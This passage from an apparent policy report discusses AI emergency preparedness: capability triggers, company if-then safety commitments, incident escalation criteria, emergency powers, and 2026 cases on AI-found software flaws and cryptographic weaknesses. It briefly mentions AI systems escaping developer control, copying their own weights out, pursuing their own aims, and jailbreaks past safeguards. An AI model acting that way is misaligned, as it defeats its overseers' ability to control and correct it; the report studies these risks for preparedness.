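A capability trigger can start the work before anyone is harmed. Setting it requires an assumption about how fast the capability will grow, but not a date. Suppose the defensive work of stage 2 takes six months and the capability doubles every eight months. The capability will grow by a factor of about 1.7 during that work, so the trigger has to be set at roughly 60 per cent of the dangerous level. If the capability instead doubles every 4.7 months, the faster of AISI's two estimates, it will reach the dangerous level three and a half months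 after the trigger, two and a half months before the defence is ready.

Planners can protect themselves by setting the trigger lower. A trigger at a quarter of the dangerous level would give them more than nine months at the faster pace and 16 months at the slower pace, when they would finish the work ten months early. Planners choosing a trigger must therefore weigh the drawbacks of acting early against the harm of acting late, as the agency does when deciding when to build its team, but they need a credible upper limit on the pace of progress instead of a date.

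Events persuade people more easily than test scores, but they usually come late. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that all four kinds of serious incident in the EU's AI Act require harm to have happened, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. They contrast this with the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox because waiting for more would waste time in which others could contain it.

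Gomez and colleagues apply the same idea to AI in eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Three events lead to immediate escalation even if nobody has been hurt: a model helps someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone copies a model's weights out of the company, or a developer loses control of a model. They think this is justified when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely, and when no single organisation can see both the cause and the result. The last condition often holds for AI, because a company can see its model giving dangerous help but not what the user does with it.

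They also group incidents that share a cause. One criminal using an AI tool to rob a small firm would not call for a national response, but hundreds doing so with the same tool might. EU rules already require financial companies to add up related computer failures, and set thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or an outage of more than 24 hours. California's law instead defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

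When the team applied the criteria to ten cases, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no international response. A state's use of AI in an espionage campaign led to immediate escalation. An autonomous agent that pursued its own aims led only to an alert, and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin led to no international response. Because the team both designed the criteria and judged the results, the exercise is better evidence of where such criteria are unclear than of how often they work.

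A plan can combine triggers, and Sarma and colleagues suggest matching them to the kind of policy. Security measures should start once a model demonstrates the relevant ability, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait for observable job losses, though governments need years beforehand to build the retraining programmes and insurance systems. Research funding should not wait for any trigger.

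The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models combines a capability trigger with a forecast. It asks developers to define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Developers then estimate when their models will pass the highest tier. An accurate estimate gives the authorities time to prepare, and the capability trigger still works if the estimate is wrong.

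### If-then commitments

AI companies have used capability triggers, called if-then commitments, since 2023. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained the idea in his 2024 essay *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. A company promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain ability, and to delay the model if they are not. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to make sure customers could not easily get that help. People can agree on the promise even if they disagree about when, or whether, such a model will arrive.

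Anthropic had adopted such a policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into numbered levels, defining the early levels in detail and leaving the later ones mostly undefined. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months. By 2025, nine of the 12 company policies METR compared set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

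The commitment changed what Anthropic did at least once. In May 2025 the company activated its third level of safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop these filters.

In February 2026 the company replaced the policy and dropped the unilateral promise to pause. It gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. One company might also be unable to achieve the safeguards for later levels. RAND had judged that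 the strongest level of protection against theft by a leading state was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Competition was another reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would not stop developing a dangerous model under the new policy if a rival had already released a comparable one. That exception makes sense if you consider only one company's effect on the total risk, but if every company adopted it, the first to release a dangerous model would free all the others from their promises.

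The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires regular risk reports and a public roadmap of nonbinding goals, on which the company grades itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one goal, set in February, to build an internal system for finding ways around the company's filters by 1 January 2027. The company finished it on 6 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports another date, for a policy on the speed of AI research. Even if a company meets such dates, a model that needs the safeguard may arrive first.

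In late November the company paused anyway, without a trigger. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model by six weeks, to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay proactive and said no particular safety problem had caused it.

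This pause lacks two of the five parts of a stage. Nobody outside Anthropic confirms why it began, and Anthropic alone decides whether the conditions for ending it have been met. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, adds that no outsider ever saw the original training date, so nobody can check the delay. The 14-day wait has a clear end, but it exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

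A law could supply the missing parts. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that builds its successors, and the overall pace of development. According to Tech Trenches, the speed limit would require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Because a specific event would trigger the wait and its length would be fixed, a regulator could enforce it without first settling how capable the model is.

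### Why companies' thresholds are hard to compare

If each company sets its own triggers, a government cannot tell whether two companies have reached the same point. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording three leading developers used for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold is based on what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's is based on how much extra harm the model would cause compared with a world without generative AI. One model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had no formal threshold. An earlier version of its policy had postponed the decision, and the February version dropped the category, although the company still runs cyber tests.

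Anterola and colleagues suggest expected harm as a common unit, calculated as the number of attempted attacks a year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage each success does. In an invented example, if criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed and each success does $1 million in damage, the expected harm is $200 million a year. If a model raised the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 4 per cent, it would add $400 million, for a total of $600 million.

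The team then adjusts for how widely the company releases the model. If releasing it only to vetted customers cut exposure to a tenth, the added harm would fall from $400 million to $40 million. Under a $100 million threshold, officials would block a general release but allow a restricted one, which is the choice they face at stage 3.

The inputs are very uncertain. One recent estimate of the yearly damage from cybercrime worldwide is $500 billion, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues treat the other values in their cyber model as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. They think a threshold based on the measured rate of progress would already fit all three companies' wording on AI that automates AI research. Someone independent would still need to judge whether a company had crossed it,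 since METR and Anthropic have disagreed about whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold of that kind.

### The dispute over tripwires

Sarma and colleagues would use indicators to organise a continuing assessment, and they warn against treating them as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams, exhausted benchmarks expected to last for years and gained users very quickly, but no single milestone brought a dramatic change in policy. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that experts dispute their importance at the time, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

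But the same review recommends explicit triggers for reassessing the assumptions behind a plan, such as an AI system that can complete a software project of several weeks by itself, or AI having substantially automated more than half of AI research. The triggers would not require any particular response. Someone would still have to confirm that a trigger had been met. METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so its test could not confirm that a system can complete a project of several weeks, and the companies publish different measures of automation.

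The milestones in the warning are weak evidence against triggers, because no government had agreed in advance to do anything when a model passed a law exam. Anthropic's experience is a closer test, with mixed results. The triggers worked inside the company, which applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold. Anthropic had also hoped the triggers would persuade other companies and governments to act, but they did not. The promise to pause was never tested, because the company withdrew it first.

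Experiments on climate agreements offer another reason for doubt. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied games in which players must together contribute enough money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When the players do not know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even if everyone understands the stakes. Mengesha argues that AI developers are in a similar position, since they disagree about which level of risk is unacceptable and cannot see how the others would respond.

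Uncertainty about a threshold can make cooperation fail. Suppose ten players must contribute 100 in total to prevent a catastrophe in which each would lose 30. If each gives 10, a player who holds back 1 saves 1 and loses 30, so nobody holds back. Now suppose the threshold could lie anywhere between 50 and 150 with equal probability. Holding back 1 raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, so the player saves 1 and loses 0.3 on average. Every player has the same reason to give less, and the total falls until catastrophe is almost certain.

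Supporters of fixed commitments can draw the opposite lesson. Nobody knows exactly how capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe, but companies could agree on a line, and everyone could then see who had crossed it. An agreed line would restore cooperation only if companies were penalized for crossing it. In the game, the catastrophe itself is the penalty, but a company that crosses an agreed line faces none unless a law, a contract or a forfeited bond provides one.

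They also argue that a promise is most useful when it is hard to keep. A rule written in a calmer time can offset some of the pressure to launch when a company's rivals are launching and its investors are waiting, but it gives little protection if the company can rewrite it at that moment. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers consider the February change a broken commitment. Some concluded that no company's safety promises are worth anything, and asked why others should commit themselves if Anthropic could not. Karnofsky, whose essay had made the case for if-then commitments, supported the change.

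The two sides are closer on government plans than on company pledges. A trigger can require officials to make a decision without fixing what they decide. In the example ladder, a rule could require the responsible office to apply the listed measures within seven days of confirmation or publish its reasons for not doing so. This would still let officials respond to unforeseen circumstances. Such a rule works best if the evidence is public, but companies have so far redacted much of the best evidence.

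### Plans that already exist

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a RAND study of cases in which people can no longer restrain an autonomous AI system, found no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Governments and companies did not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs. The study recommends a shared definition, escalation procedures that companies rehearse regularly, and containment measures that work quickly. Containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, which supports setting triggers that take effect before harm occurs.

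Mengesha notes another gap in company policies, which sort their triggers by type of hazard even though a real emergency may not fit a single type. A cyberattack could disable the safety systems of a biology laboratory. A model could copy itself out of a company and then fail to improve itself, leaving officials unsure how dangerous it was. The policies contain no explicit response to either case.

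China includes AI in its general emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The February 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area for monitoring. Guidelines from a national standards committee, whose current version dates from September 2025, cover ten kinds of incident at four levels of severity.

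The system is less developed for catastrophes than this outline suggests, because the existing rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, as Zhang and colleagues find. They recommend that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and adopt if-then policies, which would fill in the first two phases. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI already uses if-then rules. Models that approach a "yellow line" get extra protection and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release.

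The United States has a staged response plan for ordinary cyberattacks. In 2016 President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41, and officials drew up a scale from 0 to 5 to go with it. An attack at level 3 or above counted as significant, and the agencies involved would form a joint group to coordinate the response. The Justice Department, acting mainly through the FBI, would lead the investigation, while the Department of Homeland Security helped the victims. The group would dissolve once the agencies no longer needed such close coordination. Because the scale rates attacks, it has no level for a laboratory finding that a model could carry out a severe one, so it begins roughly where stage 4 of the example does.

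International arrangements are at an earlier stage. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments would still have to decide which incidents to report, and the criteria from Gomez and colleagues are one possible starting point.

### Emergency powers

The measures at stage 4 require legal powers that some governments do not have. According to TIME, a London think tank's report concludes that the British government lacks the emergency powers to deal with an AI-enabled terrorist attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The think tank wants officials to be able to compel technology companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models during an emergency.

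When a government escalates without an agreed procedure, a restriction on some users can end up cutting off everyone, as happened in the United States in June. According to *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026), officials contacted Anthropic at 1 pm on a Friday and cited a threat to national security without giving details. By 5.30 pm the company had received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it switched both models off for everyone.

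Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the trigger justified the response. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It argued that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It also said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. This is only Anthropic's account, and the government's letter did not include its evidence.

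The government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos, then lifted the remaining restrictions at the end of June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic then said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity and a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks. With such a scale, the government and Anthropic might have settled in hours whether the June finding was serious.

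Winter and Bullock leave emergency powers out of their programme because they fear abuse. But the June order shows that a government without purpose-built powers can still act forcefully by using laws written for something else. Leaving the powers undefined does not prevent their use, and it means nobody has written down their limits.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares this fear but wants legislators to limit emergency powers now, before anyone is tempted to misuse them. Many American states let a governor declare an emergency over any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. The governor may then be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Legislators wrote many of these laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but a governor could use them against an AI company.

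Its proposals cover three of the five parts of a stage. A governor could act only on objective findings, such as those from a technical body independent of the company involved, and not on public anxiety or a company's unexamined warning alone. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would also list which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones. Governors could still act in the first hours of a real crisis.

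The think tank cites COVID-19 as a warning against waiting to limit emergency powers. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after governors had already used the powers, which the think tank believes made the reforms needlessly partisan.

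An objective trigger needs an independent body that can report within hours. CAISI, the obvious American candidate, is small and has little formal influence. If a state adopted the Cato rules without funding such a body, its governor could be unable to act lawfully when an attack began, or could end up relying on the company's own account of what its model had done.

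## What did the sudden advances of 2026 show about preparation?

Anthropic had no government plan to follow when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so it decided for itself who could use the model. When weaknesses in cryptography came to light in December, many organisations had already been replacing their ciphers on a timetable for years. The two cases give some evidence about how improvisation and dated plans perform when AI advances faster than people expect.

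### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the weeks before the announcement, the model found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

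Anthropic chose these examples itself, so the tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) are better evidence. In some of them, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours, and it did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A 38 per cent rise in the average number of steps therefore raised the share of attacks completed from none to three in ten, much as in the ten-step task.

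People had forecast the direction of this change but not its size. AISI had tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023 and had revised its estimate of how fast it was improving only two months earlier, but Mythos Preview still exceeded the trend. Some people had also worked out how to respond to such a model. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, recall that in May 2025 they proposed a "rapid response force of keystone defenders", small coalitions in which AI developers would help the makers of essential software find and fix flaws. They named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as possible members, and all three became partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic released the model to defenders.

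Anthropic formed the coalition only after seeing what the model could do, though, and announced the programme six weeks after it started using the model in-house. Some of the necessary capacity already existed. The software industry had a convention of keeping a new flaw private for up to 90 days while developers fixed it, AISI had its simulated networks ready, and the largest partners had their own security teams. Anthropic had to improvise the list of partners, the rules for access and a system for outside security firms to check the model's findings. It gave access to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others, offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

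### How long the head start lasted

Glasswing was an attempt to use the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability like this one becomes widely available. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at whichever models are currently the most advanced from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Governments can track the most advanced models because few companies can afford to build them. But a fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach every year, so restrictions on it must cover more and more people and eventually fail. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until anyone with a large plot of land had enough in the soil.

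Toner suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. Companies can delay the spread of a capability, as Anthropic did by limiting access, or people can recognise earlier that it is coming. For example, defenders could have started work in November 2025, when AISI already estimated that hacking ability was doubling every eight months. That would have added about five months to the buffer, even if no one knew when Mythos Preview would arrive.

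Estimates of how long defenders had left varied widely. *Post-Mythos, defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Lee Klarich, chief technology officer of Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, who in May gave organisations "a narrow three-to-five-month window" before AI-driven attacks started to become normal. That period ended between mid-August and mid-October. In June, a joint statement covered in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* also gave a timeline of months, not years. The same month, Ee and Kraprayoon estimated from past trends that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about eight months, which would mean a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview in early December. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the country would face AI-powered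 attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

These estimates refer to different events, some of which came much sooner than others. OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview's April result within about six weeks. By mid-May, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, the same as Mythos Preview had in April, although a newer version of Mythos Preview was already ahead again. Epoch AI notes that sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe.

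The companies continued to control access after several models had these abilities. In September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In October Anthropic replaced its original arrangement with three levels of access for security professionals. These controls cannot restrict a model that anyone can download and run. If open models lag by four to seven months, as AISI found, an open equivalent of the April model would appear between August and November. AISI's comparison used an open model from June, which is too early to test that prediction.

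Klarich's prediction is hard to judge because nobody defined when AI-driven attacks would count as normal. At the end of November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, blamed AI for a recent increase in cyberattacks, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. But that month the NCSC was still describing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure as a future danger. If the shortest estimate was about severe attacks, it was probably too early. Defenders who acted on it would still have lost little, since they had not finished the work by December.

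### Finding flaws was faster than fixing them

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report on the programme's first weeks. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

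The backlog then grew. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 open-source projects. It knew of patches for 629 of these flaws (about 12 per cent), up from 421 in early September. Maintainers were therefore patching roughly 25 a week, and at that rate they would need more than three years to fix the other 4,458. The real backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some of those flaws may not be real, and it may have missed some patches. But outside firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found, so many more reports could follow.

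Organisations with paid engineers did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using Claude Opus 4.6. Customers using a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to companies fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. People who knew the code and had time to repair it were scarce, and they would have been useful whenever the model arrived.

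Tools built beforehand also kept their value. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found that it could not just ask the model to find flaws in a large body of code. It divided the work among about 50 AI agents with narrow assignments, then had a separate agent, running a different model, try to disprove each finding. According to Buntz, Mozilla reached a similar conclusion and treats the system around the model as the lasting asset, because each stronger model can be put into it.

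Critics doubt that Mythos Preview mattered as much as Anthropic claimed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that it finds flaws better than other models, and criticises the company for withholding details about a programme that had produced almost no patches. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, reported that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in 178,000 lines of code. AISI's results show a real advance in carrying out long attacks on undefended networks, but not how much better the model was at finding flaws in software that experts had already searched.

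Anthropic's own figures also have problems. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the company's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while its public ledger listed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. If Claude overrates a minor flaw when repair capacity is scarce, maintainers may work on it while a serious one waits.

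A patch also protects only those who install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built eight working attacks from them. In a 2020 analysis of flaws that were already public, attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 out of 25. A hospital that installs updates every few months may therefore be in more danger after a patch appears than before, unless it changes its routine.

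Rushing software patches can cause other failures. In 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Cloudflare's security chief warned that releasing patches faster than engineers can test them creates worse bugs. Dividing a network into sections, so that an intruder in one cannot reach the others, limits the damage even when nobody knows which flaw the intruder will use. A water company could have done this in 2024 or 2025 without a forecast of Mythos Preview.

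Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which only gains time. They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit hospitals and water companies, and send engineers to help install them. One US programme is spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching software flaws in hospitals. Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American firms that already had strong security teams, so organisations with the fewest staff had little chance to use that extra time directly.

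### A migration planned around dates

In cryptography, governments had prepared for a threat from quantum computers rather than from AI. Public-key ciphers, which protect banking, messages and software updates, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of these problems. Post-quantum cryptography replaces these ciphers with ones based on problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

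The US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the development of quantum-resistant ciphers in 2015 guidance, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Time to Prepare US National Security Systems (NSS) for Quantum Computing Risks*. In 2022, citing foreign work on quantum computing, the NSA set requirements for the government's most sensitive networks. Browsers and cloud services had to support the new ciphers by 2025 and use them exclusively by 2033, and software signing had to complete the switch by 2030, according to FCW's *How NSA plans to shield high-impact systems against quantum threats* (2022).

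Other plans also had dates. The US standards body NIST worked towards milestones in 2030 and 2035. In March 2025 Britain asked organisations to plan their migration by 2028, upgrade their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035 (NCSC, *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration*). In June 2026 a US executive order moved the federal deadline for finishing from 2035 to 2030.

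### Mosca's inequality

A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows why these plans had to start long before anyone built a large quantum computer. Suppose the data must stay secret for x years, the migration will take y years, and somebody will be able to break the cipher in z years. If x + y > z, it is already too late to protect all the data.

The rule works because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them after the cipher breaks. The last message under the old cipher goes out y years from now and must stay secret for another x years. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*.

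Suppose a clinic must keep each record secret for ten years after sending it, migrating to a new cipher will take five years, and its current cipher will be broken in 12. Records sent in the next two years are safe, because they will no longer need to be secret when the cipher is broken. Those sent between years 2 and 5 will be readable while they are still sensitive, for up to three years. To avoid this, the clinic would have had to start migrating three years ago.

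A planner can also turn the rule around and ask how long the old cipher must hold for each migration date.

| Migration finishes | Data secret for 1 year | Data secret for 10 years | Data secret for 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2037 | Mid-2052 |
| End of 2030 | End of 2031 | End of 2040 | End of 2055 |
| End of 2035 | End of 2036 | End of 2045 | End of 2060 |

An organisation can work out for itself how long its secrets must stay safe (x) and how long it will take to replace its encryption (y), but it needs a forecast of how long its current cipher will hold (z). A rough forecast may be enough. An organisation that must protect secrets for 25 years and has a 2035 deadline for replacing its cipher is relying on that cipher until 2060, and few people would confidently promise that it will last that long.

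Digital signatures, which prove that a software update comes from its maker, do not need to stay secret, so x is zero for them. But y can be very long if a device has its signature-checking method built into the hardware. A machine bought today that stays in service for 15 years and cannot be updated needs that method to stay secure until late 2041. Past migrations have also been slow. Qryptonic (2025), a company that sells cryptographic security services, cites NIST's finding that the full move from an older cipher, Triple DES, to its successor, AES, took 23 years.

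### The discoveries of 2026

The published plans assumed that z depended mainly on quantum computers. In July, researchers using Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES. Neither finding affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought this was about the best time for AI to become good at such work, because the world was choosing new ciphers and could still discard weak ones.

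After the July results, the public had about four months' notice that AI could find new weaknesses in ciphers, but no indication of which cipher in use might be next. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said exactly when they found the weaknesses they disclosed in December, so outsiders cannot tell how much warning officials had.

On 30 November Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new post-quantum standards. It described a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer far more powerful than anyone expects to build. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, one of the outside cryptographers who assessed the research, said that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. Anthropic was nonetheless somewhat less confident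 in the mathematics over the long run.

Two days later the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their migration immediately. The NSA and two other US agencies said separately that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the NSA's instructions, which include inventorying every cipher in use, putting the new standards into purchase contracts and replacing hardware where necessary. Britain's NCSC confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery unexpected but broadly within the scenarios his agency had considered, and said the 2031 and 2035 targets were still sufficient, as CNA reports.

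OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's November research. Neither company has named an algorithm. Both will finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier, and both are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

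Planners adopted the new standards because they feared quantum computers, but the standards also protect against these weaknesses. By early December, post-quantum encryption already covered 70 per cent of British internet traffic, according to Whitehouse, and Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* puts the share of human traffic reaching Cloudflare's network at 73 per cent. Most web users already had some protection. Internal company systems, old equipment and devices with built-in signature checks are harder to change, and traffic figures do not measure them.

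The companies' old date also seems to have reflected priorities as much as technical limits, since they had expected to need several more years and now plan to finish within about seven months. They have more engineers and newer systems than a hospital or a water company, so their speed is a poor guide to how quickly others can move. But other organisations that planned to finish in 2035 could check how much of their schedule is waiting rather than necessary work.

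### What the ability to swap ciphers would have changed

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace a cipher quickly without disrupting the systems that use it. An agile organisation knows where it uses each cipher and can change one through an ordinary software update. Its equipment has spare memory and processing power, since a replacement may need more of both. The NSA included agility in its December instructions. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the agency's warning that the algorithms in some hardware may be hard to update for as long as the device is in service.

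Agility shortens y, the time needed to replace a cipher. Suppose two companies learn that a cipher will break in a year, and one can replace it in three months while the other needs five years. The first company can protect its software updates nine months before the break, but the second company's updates will be open to forgery for four years. With agility, organizations would have responded to the December news with a routine replacement instead of a search through old systems to find out which ciphers they use.

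However, agility does not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. If both companies' records must stay secret for ten years, anything they sent in the past nine years will be readable too soon. The agile company then exposes another three months of records, while the other exposes another five years. To protect long-lived secrets, an organisation has to change ciphers before it gets a warning, and that requires some forecast of the danger.

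Agility would also help if the new standards proved weak. Several cryptographers responded to the November research by recommending hybrid schemes, which combine ciphers based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break them all. A system that accepts several ciphers can be tricked into using the weakest one, so operators have to switch off the old ciphers once the new ones work. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor warned that critical infrastructure and organisations with few resources may struggle to move quickly, according to The Free Press Journal.

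### How far two cases can support a general lesson

Both cases come from computer security in 2026, and Anthropic had a part in each. Software engineers can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, but a laboratory facing a new virus has to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine. The public learned of both cases because companies chose to disclose them. If another company had found similar abilities and kept quiet, or if attackers had found them first, officials might have had no time to prepare. The lack of a catastrophe after April is weak evidence that Glasswing worked, since nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without it.

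In April, defenders knew what kind of help they would need, but few governments or companies had paid for enough people to check reports and repair open-source code. In December, by contrast, much of the slow work was already done because governments had taken a forecast threat seriously. A planner who refused to use forecasts might have funded cryptographic agility, which helps when any cipher is broken, but would have had less reason to spend years designing and standardising new ciphers.

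That forecast was useful even though it was wrong about the cause and the year. The NSA began urging the work in 2015, and NIST published the first finished standards about nine years later, in August 2024. The weaknesses became public a little over two years after that. If AI models had found them in 2022, organisations could have drawn up inventories and prepared their systems, but they would have had no finished standard to switch to.

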